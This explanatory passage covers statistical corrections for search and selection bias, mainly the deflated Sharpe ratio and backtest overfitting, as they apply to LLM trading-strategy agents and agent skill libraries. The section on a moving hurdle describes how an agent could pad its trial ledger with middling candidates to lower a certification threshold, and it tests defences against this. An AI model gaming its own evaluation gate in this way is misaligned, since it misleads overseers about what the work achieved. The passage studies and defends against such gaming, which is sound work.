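The tutorial's 90% figure means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio was exactly 1.79 would have a measured ratio below 2.5 about 90% of the time. The tutorial misreads it as a 90% chance that the strategy has a positive Sharpe ratio. The chance that the winner is good also depends on how many good strategies were in the search. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists this misreading of p-values among five common errors in using the Sharpe ratio.

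### How many tries a record can support

The same theorem, turned around, gives the minimum backtest length. Over y years, the annual Sharpe ratio of a useless strategy has a standard deviation of about 1/√y. If z is the expected best from the table above, the best of N useless strategies will average z/√y. Keeping that average down to a chosen ratio R requires

y = (z / R)² years, which is always less than 2 ln N / R²

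With R set at 1, two years of data support at most seven independent tries, five years support 45, and ten years support more than 700. Doubling the record from five years to ten therefore allows about 16 times as many tries.

When someone tries 45 useless strategies on five years of data, the best Sharpe ratio among them averages 1 and has about a 44% chance of reaching 1. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 235 tries. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they write that anyone who tries more than 45 strategies on that much data is "almost guaranteed" to find a useless one with a ratio of 1. They also say that a record of the minimum length is necessary but not sufficient, since a longer backtest can still be overfitted.

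Trying more edits to an agent requires more test tasks, just as trying more trading strategies requires more years of data. If the agent's base success rate is 60%, the best of 100 useless edits will look 5 percentage points better than the base, on average, on a test of about 615 tasks. With 1,000 useless edits, the test needs about 1,020 tasks to keep that average at 5 points.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

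Deflation relies on a formula for how luck behaves. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, offer a check that relies on the data instead. They ask how often the strategy that wins on one half of the data ends up in the bottom half of the field on the other:

1. Make a table with a row for each day and a column for every strategy tried.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, usually 16.
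3. List every way of choosing half of the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870.
4. For each choice, find the strategy that did best on the chosen blocks and look up its rank among all the strategies on the remaining blocks.
5. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of choices in which that rank is below the median.

The two halves of each split are the same size, and each is used once for choosing and once for testing. If the strategies are all useless, the winner's later rank is random and the result should be around 50%. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting anything above 5%. In their overfitted example, the figure was 74%. Every winner had a positive Sharpe ratio on the half used to choose it, but 78% lost money on the other half. When they tested a real investment strategy, only about 3% lost money.

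The measure describes the selection process, so it can mislead about the winner. A hundred equally good strategies would also score about 50%, because it wouldn't matter which one won. A process can also score near zero while its winners lose money, if the other strategies lose more. The 12,870 splits all reshuffle the same 16 blocks, so they provide much less evidence than 12,870 independent draws would. Bailey and colleagues put the standard error below 0.0045, but they used a formula for independent draws.

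They prefer this method to reserving one stretch of data for a final test, partly because such a test ignores the number of tries. That objection seems weak when the researcher uses the reserved data only once, because a single test of one winner on new data is unbiased however many tries came before it. The problem starts when the researcher gets a disappointing result and goes back to try again.

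An agent's developers can run the same check with tasks in place of days. Forty tasks divided into eight blocks of five give 70 splits. The check requires the result of every edit on every task and, like the Reality Check, doesn't remove adaptive dependence.

### The best of 100 edits

Suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks. It tries 100 edits to its instructions on the same 40 tasks, and with the best edit it solves 34 of them, or 85%. The probability that a single useless edit would do this well is 0.0006. The probability that at least one of 100 independent useless edits would do this well is 1 − (1 − 0.0006)^100, or about 0.06. With this exact correction, the result falls just short of significance at the usual threshold of 0.05.

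To deflate the score, replace the Sharpe ratio with the success rate. Its standard error is 7.7 points when the true rate is 60%, and the skewness and kurtosis terms are no longer needed, because a success rate isn't divided by an estimated standard deviation. The best of 100 useless edits should reach 60 + 2.53 × 7.7, or 79.6%. The winner is 5.4 points above that, or 0.70 standard errors, and Φ(0.70) is about 0.76. (With the standard error for a true rate of 85%, which is smaller, the result would be 0.83.)

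So the result is borderline under the exact correction, but its deflated probability is far below 0.95. They differ because the exact correction measures how often the best of 100 useless edits would solve 34 tasks, while deflation measures how often a single edit with a true success rate of 79.6% would do so. That rate is the average score of the best useless edit, so it already includes the luck of picking the best, and deflation then adds the full error of a single score.

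That counts some of the luck twice. Single scores vary with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, but the best of 100 scores varies by only about 3.3 points, because in nearly every search some edit gets very lucky. The consequences are large when each rule has to decide which edits to keep:

| Promotion rule for the best of 100 edits | Tasks it must solve, out of 40 | Chance of promoting something when all 100 are useless | Chance that an edit with a true rate of 85% passes |
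|---|---|---|---|
| p-value below 0.05, ignoring the search | 30 | 97% | 97% |
| Exact correction, 0.05 | 35 | 1.4% | 43% |
| Deflated probability above 0.95 | 37 | 0.04% | 13% |

The deflated rule looks like a 5% test, but it falsely promotes an edit in only about one search in 2,000. It also rejects most edits that would have been a huge improvement. Someone managing other people's savings might accept that trade. For an agent whose edits are easy to undo, the rule is probably too strict, and the exact correction is just as easy to compute.

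### The count must be honest

Every number above depends on N. If the agent had recorded only 10 of its 100 edits, the hurdle would have been 72% and the deflated probability 0.95, which is enough to pass. Small errors in the count are harmless because the expected best grows slowly with N, but people who forget their failures can easily undercount by a factor of ten.

*A Data Science Solution to the Multiple-Testing Crisis in Financial Research* (2019) therefore recommends that researchers publish the results they discarded. Software can record these results more reliably than people can. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes a system in which a language model composes trading strategies. Every candidate must pass through a single evaluation function that records it, so the trial ledger is complete.

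A complete ledger can set a very high hurdle. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) evaluated its trading strategies on a 139-day test period, with 545 trials in the ledger. The hurdle was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or more than 4 annualized, and no strategy came close. It was that high mainly because the test period was short. With the same 139 days, tripling the trials to about 1,600 would raise the hurdle only to 0.29.

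### Trials that overlap

The theorem assumes independent trials, but most searches try many versions of the same idea. If the 8,800 rules in the random-price search above had been independent, the best would be expected to have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 over four years. The actual best was 1.27, which is about what the best of 100 independent rules would reach on average. Overlap among the rules would lower the expected best score, but one random series is weak evidence that overlap caused this gap.

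The effective number of trials is the number of independent trials equivalent to a set of overlapping ones. Wikipedia's *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* credits López de Prado with a 2018 method that estimates it by clustering. The method groups strategies whose returns move together and combines each group into a single return series. N is then the number of groups, and √V is the spread of their Sharpe ratios.

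Other estimates of the number of independent trials give quite different answers. In the searches studied in *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), about 100 recorded trials were equivalent to 10 to 32 independent ones by the Kish effective size and 6 to 8 by a formula that uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Counting distinct hypotheses gave 22 to 44. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) compares the settings of the strategies rather than their returns. For an agent, the equivalent would be comparing the wording of its edits rather than the tasks they solve, but differently worded edits can easily have the same effect.

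The number of tries counted can decide the outcome. For the edit that solved 34 tasks, the deflated probability is 0.76 if the 100 edits count as 100 tries, 0.84 if they count as 44, and 0.97 if they count as 7.

Some of these formulas also measure something slightly different from the expected best score. Suppose that all the edits share half of the noise variance in each edit's score, roughly as Hu and Tang found. The best of 100 useless edits would then score 74% on average, about the same as the best of 16 independent edits. The usual Kish formula, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) for an average correlation ρ, would count the 100 edits as only 2, because it measures how much information the trials give about their average score. With 16 effective trials, the deflated probability is 0.92.

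A researcher can also correct for overlap twice by mistake. Trials that share much of their noise have similar scores, so √V measured across the trials is already smaller. Reducing N as well would set the hurdle too low. Clustering avoids this because it takes both N and √V from the groups.

Pav (2019), in *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio*, criticises simple corrections like this as fragile, because their error rates are wrong when trials are correlated. One of Pav's alternatives accounts for the winner having had to beat the others. For independent trials, the p-value is the chance that a useless try reaches the winner's score, divided by the chance that it reaches the runner-up's. If the second-best edit solved 31 tasks, the p-value for the winner's 34 would be about 0.05. If the second-best solved 33, it would be about a third. Pav's simulations confirm that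 the test has high power when one candidate stands out and little when several are about equally good. For correlated trials, the test also needs the winner's correlation with each of the others.

Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2019), in *How should you discount your backtest PnL?*, question whether a search should be modelled as N separate draws. In their model, a researcher starts with one genuine strategy. If its backtest falls short of a required Sharpe ratio, the researcher tweaks it until it passes, and each tweak slightly worsens the strategy's true performance. For typical parameter values, the backtested ratio is about twice the true one. This matches the practice of halving backtested Sharpe ratios, which Harvey and Liu criticise.

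An agent that keeps editing its current instructions is more like this researcher than like someone picking strategies at random. In the model, a longer backtest doesn't solve the problem, because the researcher keeps tweaking the strategy until it passes. With a required ratio of 0.7 and a true ratio of 0.5, even a very long backtest overstates performance by more than half. But the model makes the pessimistic assumption that every tweak does harm, and a researcher facing a long record might give up sooner.

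### Which spread to use

The hurdle is proportional to √V, so an error in the spread matters more than the same percentage error in the count. The original method measures the spread as the standard deviation of the trials' scores. The alternative is to calculate how much the scores of useless strategies would vary over a record of the same length. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* takes the second approach because most of its recorded trials had no Sharpe ratio.

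In the example with a Sharpe ratio of 2.5, the measured variance of 0.5 across trials gives a hurdle of 1.79 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.90. Useless strategies would have a calculated variance of only about 0.2 over five years. Using that figure instead lowers the hurdle to 1.14 and raises the deflated Sharpe ratio to 0.99. The measured variance may be higher because some strategies were better than others. If so, using it to set the hurdle counts those real differences as luck.

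Failed trials can badly distort the measured spread. If 5 of the agent's 100 edits contain a mistake that makes the agent fail every task, the standard deviation of the scores roughly doubles, to 15 points. The hurdle rises to 98%, so even an edit that solved 39 of the 40 tasks wouldn't reach it. *What survives honest evaluation?* excludes some deliberately planted trials from its calculation for this reason.

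Very similar trials have the opposite effect. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tested 901 versions of a strategy that trades the shares of PepsiCo against those of Coca-Cola. The best version had an annual Sharpe ratio of only 0.28 and a deflated ratio of 0.423. A deflated ratio below 0.5 means that the best version fell short of the hurdle, but the gap was small, which implies that the 901 results were close together. A calculated spread and a count of 901 would have given a much higher hurdle.

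For an agent tested on pass-or-fail tasks, the calculated spread is usually the safer choice. It depends only on the base success rate and the number of tasks, so broken edits can't change it. It still has to be used with an effective number of trials.

### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

López de Prado has since revised the method with Lipton and Zoonekynd. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, which first appeared in 2025, brings together the probabilistic and deflated ratios with methods for controlling the false discovery rate. *Sharpe Ratio Non-IID Corrections*, an instruction file for coding agents from skills.sh, gives the formulas in the paper's March 2026 version.

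For a search, the most important change in the new version is meant to avoid counting luck twice. The hurdle is still the expected best score, but the divisor is now the standard deviation of the *best* score instead of the full error of a single score. For the edit that solved 34 tasks, the divisor falls from 7.7 to about 3.3 points, and the deflated probability rises from 0.76 to about 0.95. That leaves a probability of about 0.05, close to the 0.06 from the exact correction. Because the two versions can give such different results, anyone who quotes a deflated ratio now has to say which one they used.

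Another change allows for returns that depend on earlier returns. A fund whose returns move smoothly and slowly has less independent information in its record than a fund with the same number of unrelated monthly returns. The instruction file gives the example of a hedge fund with 24 monthly returns, a skewness of −2.4, a kurtosis of 10 and a correlation of 0.2 between one month and the next. The standard error of its monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.38, compared with 0.21 under the usual assumption of independent, normal returns. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to markets where calm and turbulent periods come in runs. Similarly, a test set with several near-copies of the same task provides less independent information about an agent than a set with the same number of distinct tasks.

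The revision also covers searches whose history is lost. Instead of counting the tries, the user estimates what fraction of the strategies tried are genuine and how well a genuine one performs. The method then finds the Sharpe ratio at which the false discovery rate falls to a chosen level. The instruction file recommends this method to its agent because the record of its own project's experiments cannot be recovered, and it suggests assuming that one idea in 20 is genuine. Under that assumption, if genuine strategies typically have a monthly ratio of 0.4 and the user tolerates 5% false discoveries, a 24-month record like the hedge fund's needs a ratio of 0.76. The fund's measured ratio of 0.46 is too low, although it passes a single test against zero with a probability of 0.97.

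## A language model that searches for trading strategies

In 2026 Eray Gençay, an independent researcher in Stuttgart, applied the deflated Sharpe ratio to an autonomous agent, a language model that invents trading strategies and has every backtest recorded in a trial ledger. *What survives honest evaluation?*, from August, deflates the winning strategy's score after the search ends. *Can a search hold its own bar?*, from November, applies the correction during the search, so the threshold changes with every trial.

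### How the search works

The model builds a strategy by calling tools and can't write trading code itself. The tools add approved parts: price features such as the return over the past 252 days, ways of combining them into a signal, and a method for turning the signal into holdings. The software checks each call and returns an error message that the model can act on. With these checks, 99 of 100 proposals from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were valid. In a comparison run without them, all 60 proposals contained invalid names or settings.

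Each round has four steps:

1. The model composes a strategy, following a hint such as "momentum" or "low volatility".
2. The software backtests it on a design period, charging for commissions, spreads, the effect of large orders on prices, and the borrowing of shares to sell short.
3. The result enters the trial ledger.
4. A critique of the result guides the next proposal.

The software tries up to 100 candidates, then tests the best one on a later held-out period. For 453 large US stocks, the design period was 2017 to 2021 and the held-out period was 2022 to 2025. For 39 funds that hold stocks, bonds, gold, currencies and other assets, the periods were 2007 to 2016 and 2017 to 2025.

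### What passed and what failed

In the August study, a strategy counts as certified if the 95% confidence interval for its held-out Sharpe ratio (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) is entirely above zero.

GPT-4.1's best stock strategy bet against recent price moves, with trading volume as a second signal. Its Sharpe ratio in the design period was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks. With 102 trials in the ledger, the hurdle was 1.21 and the deflated probability was 0.86, below the required 0.95. Over the next four years, the strategy returned 4.7% in total, while holding all the stocks returned 40.8%.

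| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, design period | Sharpe ratio, held-out period | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks: GPT-4.1's best | 1.69 | 0.18 | No |
| Stocks: Claude Sonnet 5's best | 0.44 | −0.33 | No |
| Funds: the agent's best | 0.37 | −0.23 | No |
| Funds: following each fund's own trend | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Funds: random holdings | −0.57 | 0.55 | No |
| Funds: holding all 39 | 0.33 | 0.71 | Yes |
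| S&P 500 fund, same years as the funds | 0.42 | 0.85 | Yes |

The random portfolio gained 23% in the nine held-out years and had a higher Sharpe ratio than the trend strategy. Profit on new data is therefore weak evidence of skill when the whole market is rising.

The probability of backtest overfitting was an inconsistent warning sign. It was 0.80 for the funds, where the agent's winner went on to lose money. In GPT-4.1's stock search, the winner's performance collapsed, but the probability was only 0.01 because most of the other candidates also did badly.

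Gençay also tested the rules from his own gold-trading system. He had fixed them in advance, so he did not correct their results for search. They earned 34% in the design period and then lost 13% in the held-out period, when gold returned 257%.

### A strategy that could see tomorrow's prices

Gençay planted one strategy that used the next day's return, a feature the agent's tools did not offer. The strategy's Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design period and 51.5 in the held-out period. Its deflated probability was 1.00, and it also passed the test for backtest overfitting.

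Deflation tests whether luck could explain a score, and it correctly ruled out luck here. Over five years, the Sharpe ratio of a useless strategy has a standard deviation of about 0.45. For the best of N useless strategies to average 34.7, N would have to be a number with more than a thousand digits. But nobody could have earned the simulated profit, because the strategy used future data. It did so on the held-out data too, so the held-out test did not catch the problem. An agent that can read the answer file for every task would pass a held-out test in the same way.

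A Sharpe ratio of 35 is suspicious, but leaks of future information with smaller effects are harder to notice. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a rule that buys after good earnings headlines and sells short after bad ones. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. Many of the headlines had appeared after the market closed, but the backtest traded at that day's closing price. When it used the correct publication times and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

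Leaks like this need a different kind of test. Wang's software replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and replays the agent's recorded replies. If anything the agent was shown up to that day changes, information has leaked from the future. The test caught all 48 planted leaks when the chosen days were days when the agent made decisions, but with days at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data. Developers of other agents could try something similar by scrambling the answer file, which should not change anything the agent sees before it answers.

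It is safer to make the leak impossible, as Gençay did by leaving future returns out of the agent's tools. A search also needs a complete ledger, which solves a separate problem.

### A hurdle that moves with the search

In the November study, a new candidate replaces the incumbent only if it beats the best score so far and exceeds the current hurdle:

hurdle = √V × K(N)

V is the variance of the scores in the ledger. K(N) is the count factor from the deflation formula, about 2.53 for 100 trials. When the search ends, the software checks the winner against the final hurdle and can report that it found nothing certifiable. Any score above the hurdle passes, so this rule is looser than requiring a deflated probability of 0.95. GPT-4.1's earlier winner, which scored 1.69 against a hurdle of 1.21, would have passed.

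One would expect each extra trial to raise the hurdle, but an average candidate lowers it. Gençay calls this variance dilution. Suppose the ledger holds N trials and the next candidate's score equals their average:

1. The sum of squared distances from the average stays the same. The variance now divides that sum by N instead of N − 1, so √V falls by a fraction of about 1/(2N).
2. K(N) grows roughly like √(2 ln N), so one more trial raises it by a fraction of about 1/(2N ln N).
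3. The hurdle therefore changes by a fraction of about −(1/(2N)) × (1 − 1/ln N), which is negative once N is 3 or more.

At N = 100, adding an average candidate lowers the spread by 0.5% and raises the count factor by 0.1%, so the hurdle falls by about 0.4%.

Suppose an early strategy passed with a score of 1.30, but the hurdle has risen to 1.34 after 100 trials. The strategy would now fail the final check. If the agent adds ten average candidates, the hurdle drops to about 1.29 and the strategy passes, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

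A candidate doesn't have to be exactly average to lower the hurdle. Adding a candidate whose score is d standard deviations from the average changes the hurdle by a fraction of about (d² − 1 + 1/ln N)/(2N). At N = 100, any candidate within about 0.9 standard deviations of the average lowers it. In an ordinary search d² averages about 1, so the hurdle rises slowly. It falls steadily only if the search keeps producing middling candidates, which is very easy to do by making minor variations on a middling strategy.

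Gençay tested two defences. The first sets a minimum variance of 0.12, based on earlier searches, so the hurdle can't fall below about 0.88 at 100 trials. The second never lets the hurdle fall, which removes the reward for padding the ledger, but a few broken candidates with terrible scores could raise the hurdle permanently.

To test the defences, he inserted 30 near-average copies into 12 recorded searches after the 30th trial. The unprotected hurdle fell by a median of 0.18, and the hurdle with a variance floor fell by 0.05. At least one later candidate cleared the unprotected hurdle in 4 of the 12 searches, compared with one search under each defence.

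The evidence that a model would exploit the loophole unprompted is weaker. When GPT-4.1 could see an unprotected hurdle, 69% of its candidates were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it saw only the raw results and 64% with a hurdle that couldn't fall. Each condition had only three runs, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

An agent tested on pass-or-fail tasks can avoid the problem by using the calculated spread. The ledger then affects only the count factor, and extra candidates can only raise the hurdle.

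Gençay used the full count of trials, N, during the search instead of the effective number, because near-copies would reduce the effective number as well as the spread, making the hurdle even easier to lower. He calculated the effective number only afterwards. By the strictest measure, about 100 trials in these searches were worth only 6 to 8 independent ones. Using the effective number would have lowered the hurdles by 0.19 to 0.36, so the searches faced a stricter test than their variety justified.

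### What the searches reported

The November study ran 53 searches. Of the 37 gated searches, where candidates had to clear the hurdle, 36 returned nothing certifiable. All 16 ungated searches returned a strategy because the design gave them no option to return nothing.

The gate did not lead to better strategies. On US stocks, the strategies from ungated GPT-4.1 searches had a median held-out Sharpe ratio of −0.22, and those from Claude Sonnet 5 had a median of 0.38. The one strategy that passed the gate scored 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54. Every interval in the study included zero, whether or not the search was gated.

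An early-stopping rule ended each search once the hurdle had been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. Searches then stopped after 8 or 9 trials, which cut the cost per search from about $1.80 to $0.10, and the held-out results were not clearly different. But a search that stops that soon would miss a good strategy that the model would have proposed later, for example on the fortieth trial.

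### Good judgement or too little data

The gate may have rejected these strategies because they were worthless, or because it would have rejected almost any strategy. The study included no strategy known to have an edge, so it can't show how often the gate rejects a good one.

A rough calculation suggests that this would happen often. With five years of design data and a hurdle of 1.21, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 has about a 9% chance of passing, and one with a true ratio of 1 has about a 32% chance.

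The held-out test had little power either, since four years of data leave a standard error of about 0.5 in an annual Sharpe ratio:

| True Sharpe ratio | Chance that a four-year interval lies above zero | Years needed for a 50% chance | Years needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 43 | 87 |
| 0.6 | 22% | 11 | 22 |
| 1.0 | 52% | 4 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 85% | 2 | 3.5 |

Gençay gives a figure of about eleven years for a ratio of 0.6, but the table shows that the test would still miss the edge half the time. An S&P 500 fund had a ratio of 0.67 from 2022 to 2025, which is too low to pass the test with four years of data. The certified funds had nine years of held-out data.

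The count of 36 out of 37 is also weaker evidence than it appears. If all the candidates had been useless and independent, the best score would have exceeded the expected best in about four searches out of ten. It did so in only one of the 37, which suggests that the hurdle was too high for these overlapping candidates. Most of the searches also used the same stocks over the same years, so they weren't separate pieces of evidence.

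Even so, declining to certify was reasonable, because the evidence for each strategy was weak and an investor who acts on weak evidence can lose money. The results rule out large, easily found edges in this system but provide little evidence about modest ones. The obvious response to low statistical power is to run more tests. An agent can do that when each test costs a few cents, but an investor has to wait for new prices.

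Both studies have the same author and share most of their code. They used daily prices, mostly simple price features, and two models that may not search as well as newer ones. The stock list was mainly companies that were still prominent at the end of the period, which should have made the agent's strategies look better than they were. The arithmetic of variance dilution applies to any search whose hurdle is measured this way, but the failure to find an edge is a narrower result that needs to be confirmed with other systems.

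### Other retests of trading agents

FinMem is a trading agent with a layered memory of past events, and its original study reported excellent results on a few well-known stocks. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, ran it again on the same six months, from October 2022 to April 2023:

| Stock | Reported Sharpe ratio | Rerun with GPT-4o-mini | Rerun with GPT-4o | Buying and holding |
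|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 2.68 | 0.93 | 0.40 | −0.34 |
| Netflix | 2.02 | 1.70 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| Microsoft | 1.44 | −0.55 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Amazon | 0.23 | 0.30 | −0.97 | −0.46 |

The choice of model and the treatment of costs may explain some of the differences. But an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4, so even the reported figures were weak evidence of skill. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that FinMem's reported gain of 23% on Microsoft became a loss of 22% when the test used slightly different dates and included trading costs.

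Selection probably contributed as well. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that FinMem's developers chose the risk setting that earned the most in the test period. Li and colleagues also ran FinMem on 91 randomly chosen stocks in tests spanning two decades. Its average Sharpe ratio was −0.25, compared with 0.32 for buying and holding the same stocks.

Wang reduced the problem of low statistical power by pooling many runs and decisions. In 91 runs, six models traded 56 large US stocks through a rally, a bear market and a crash. Wang measured their alpha, which is the return left after subtracting what the portfolio earned from its exposure to the whole market and to broad styles such as growth stocks. No run had a significant alpha, but the standard error for a single run was about 7.2 percentage points a year. Averaging over all runs gave a more precise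 estimate of −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The models are therefore unlikely to have had a useful edge on average, though an individual model could still have had one.

Wang also replaced the stock in each of the agents' 9,101 trades with random stocks from the same sector on the same day. Compared with these random picks, the agents' runs ranked at the 54th percentile on average, and runs with no skill would average the 50th. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so ranking models by single runs would mostly reflect luck.

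Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, describes a search system built independently of Gençay's. The system rejects near-copies before they use up a trial and allows only one use of the held-out data. One rule written by the model sold options on a Nasdaq-100 fund on Mondays and Tuesdays. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.94 on the discovery data, 3.34 on the validation data (from only 43 trades), and 0.26 on the held-out data. The rule made a small profit on the held-out data, but Zhang rejected it because it lost money in half of that period.

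Not all of Zhang's false winners came from small samples. In a search of 232 simple rules, all four that passed the discovery stage bought funds after either a 20-day fall or a 20-day rise, and both kinds worked because the market rose during those years. Two other findings from Zhang's campaigns did pass the tests set for them in advance. Stocks with a large share of trading outside the public exchanges tended to do worse afterwards, and the biggest losers on market-wide crash days tended to recover. Zhang presents both as research findings rather than ready-to-use strategies.

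A signal can also be real but unprofitable. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, a specially trained model's news-based forecasts had a rank correlation with the day's price moves of 0.065 in the last validation quarter, but only 0.020 in the sealed test period. Three commercial models did better at matching price moves between one day's close and the next morning's opening. They could not predict the moves after the opening, so a trader who read the same news and bought at the opening price would have been too late.

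Few studies of trading agents report enough to estimate how much of a result is luck from selecting the best of many tries. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, checked 75 papers that contained a trading test. Only 7 corrected a result for the number of tries. Another 23 gave a count of trials, but 13 of these counted repeated runs of one configuration. Such runs measure the noise in a result, not the number of alternatives tried. The median test lasted 12 months. Over one year, the best of 25 useless, independent strategies would have a Sharpe ratio of about 2 on average. This was also the median Sharpe ratio across the 13 papers that gave a comparable figure in their abstract or conclusion.

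A published list of trials can also mislead if it leaves out the failures. *Auditing LLM Alpha-Factor Mining* (He, 2026) examined a project in which a language model wrote formulas for predicting stock returns. The project had released a catalogue of 1,837 formulas, which excluded every formula that failed on new data. The paper then scored a fuller set of 923 formulas from the project and found that 252 (27%) pointed in the wrong direction. The other 73% do not show that the model had any skill, because simple untrained formulas also tended to point in the right direction.

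## Skills an agent keeps after a few successes

A search for trading strategies usually ends with one winner, but an agent with a skill library keeps every heuristic that passes some test. The test therefore has to be good enough to judge each heuristic separately. Most published systems test only lightly, adding a heuristic after a single run or after a model has read some old runs and agreed with the heuristic.

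### Promotion rules before 2025

Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as crafting a stone shovel, and writes a program for it. The agent runs the program, and a second GPT-4 agent judges from the state of the game whether the task is complete. If it is, Voyager immediately adds the program to its skill library. If not, GPT-4 revises the program, and after four failed rounds the agent moves on. Voyager keeps a list of failed tasks to guide its choice of later ones, but it does not add the failed programs to the library.

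One success is good evidence that a program works, because a program can hardly craft a shovel by luck. But the judge makes mistakes, and sometimes failed to recognise spider string as proof that the agent had beaten a spider. Even a working program may not be worth storing, since GPT-4 might write an equally good one next time. Wang and colleagues tested removing the whole skill library, but not individual skills.

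*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) stores written advice instead of programs. An agent first collects successful and failed runs on training tasks. A language model then reads either a failure and a success on the same task, or several successes on different tasks, and edits a list of insights. Each new insight starts with a score of 2. The score rises by 1 when the model upvotes or rewords the insight and falls by 1 when the model downvotes it. An insight leaves the list when its score reaches 0.

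The agent had not used the insights in any of the runs that the model reads, so these votes are not repeated trials. An insight's score measures how often the model found it relevant to past runs, and it can reach 10 before anyone has tried the insight.

In *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), a web-browsing agent handles tasks one after another, and a language model judges whether each run succeeded. The model extracts reusable routines, such as searching a shop for a product, only from runs judged successful, and adds them to the agent's memory. Another version extracts routines from examples prepared in advance, and neither version tests individual routines.

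### Promotion rules since 2025

More recent systems also learn from failures. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a model labels each run as a success or failure and writes up to three short lessons from it. The agent adds every lesson to its memory and never removes any. On a set of online shopping tasks, the model's labels were right 72.7% of the time. The agent solved about half of these tasks, so if the model mislabelled successes and failures equally often, more than a quarter of the runs it labelled successful were failures.

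Ouyang and colleagues simulated success-or-failure labels with accuracies from 70% to 90%, and the agent's success rate hardly changed. The method is therefore robust to bad labels, but the result also suggests that success isn't what makes a lesson useful. The model may be writing sensible advice that it would have given after either outcome.

In *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the agent keeps a playbook of short heuristics, each with one counter for "helpful" and one for "harmful". While solving a task, the model marks the heuristics it found useful or misleading. The agent can add a heuristic after a single run, with no minimum number of successes, and a later step removes near-duplicates. The marks are the model's own judgments of its run, so their reliability depends on the feedback it gets. When the agent had no correct answers to learn from, using the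 playbook lowered its accuracy at labelling terms in financial reports from 70.7% to 67.3%.

Some current systems score a candidate on a set of tasks before promoting it. *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) keeps a short list of the best versions of a coding agent. A version with a new skill joins the list if there is room or if it outscores the weakest version there. In one experiment, the evaluation set had only 17 questions. At a success rate of 60%, the standard error on 17 pass-or-fail questions is about 12 percentage points, so many of the promotions were probably due to luck.

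EvoSkill also logs every proposal and its score, including failures. It uses this log to help the model write better proposals, but not to correct the winning proposal's score for the number of tries.

| System | Evidence for keeping a heuristic | Successes needed | Comparison with not using it | Record of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager (2023) | A model judges the task complete | 1 | None | Failed tasks, not failed programs |
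| ExpeL (2023) | A model's votes after reading old runs | None with the insight in use | None | Failed runs, not rejected insights |
| Agent Workflow Memory (2024) | A model judges the run successful | 1 | None | None in memory |
| ReasoningBank (2025) | A model's analysis of one run | None | None | Failed runs and their lessons |
| Agentic Context Engineering (2025) | A model's analysis of one run, then its marks | None | None | "Harmful" marks |
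| EvoSkill (2026) | Score on an evaluation set | No fixed number | Only with the weakest version on the list | Every proposal |

### Three successes in three uses

Suppose an agent is stricter than most of these systems and keeps a skill only if its first three uses all succeed. Tasks succeed 70% of the time without any skill. One skill in ten raises the success rate to 90%, and the other nine have no effect.

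Out of 1,000 skills, 900 are useless and 100 are good. A useless skill passes with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, so about 309 pass. A good skill passes with probability 0.9³, or 0.729, so about 73 pass. About 81% of the skills the agent keeps are therefore useless.

| Successes required in a row | Useless skills kept, of 900 | Good skills kept, of 100 | Share of kept skills that are useless |
|---|---|---|---|
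| 1 | 630 | 90 | 88% |
| 3 | 309 | 73 | 81% |
| 10 | 25 | 35 | 42% |
| 20 | 1 | 12 | 6% |

Requiring ten out of ten still leaves about 42% useless, and it throws away nearly two thirds of the good skills.

Longer streaks help slowly because a success is weak evidence when most tasks succeed anyway. Each success multiplies the odds that a skill is good by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. The odds start at 1 to 9, so it takes nine successes in a row to make the skill more likely good than useless. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.3, or one third, which cancels more than four successes, so an agent that records only its successes discards the more informative results.

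### Why a good record can mislead

The main problem in this example is that a success record leaves out what would have happened without the skill. Selection luck is a smaller problem because the agent never picks the best of many scores.

Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, measured how much this matters. They took 20 skills for logic problems and medical calculations and ran each on 12 tasks, once with the skill and once without. With the skill, 227 of the 240 runs succeeded. But 204 of those tasks also succeeded without it. The skills rescued 23 tasks and spoiled 7. In general,

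success record = share solved both ways + share solved only with the skill

benefit = share solved only with the skill − share solved only without it

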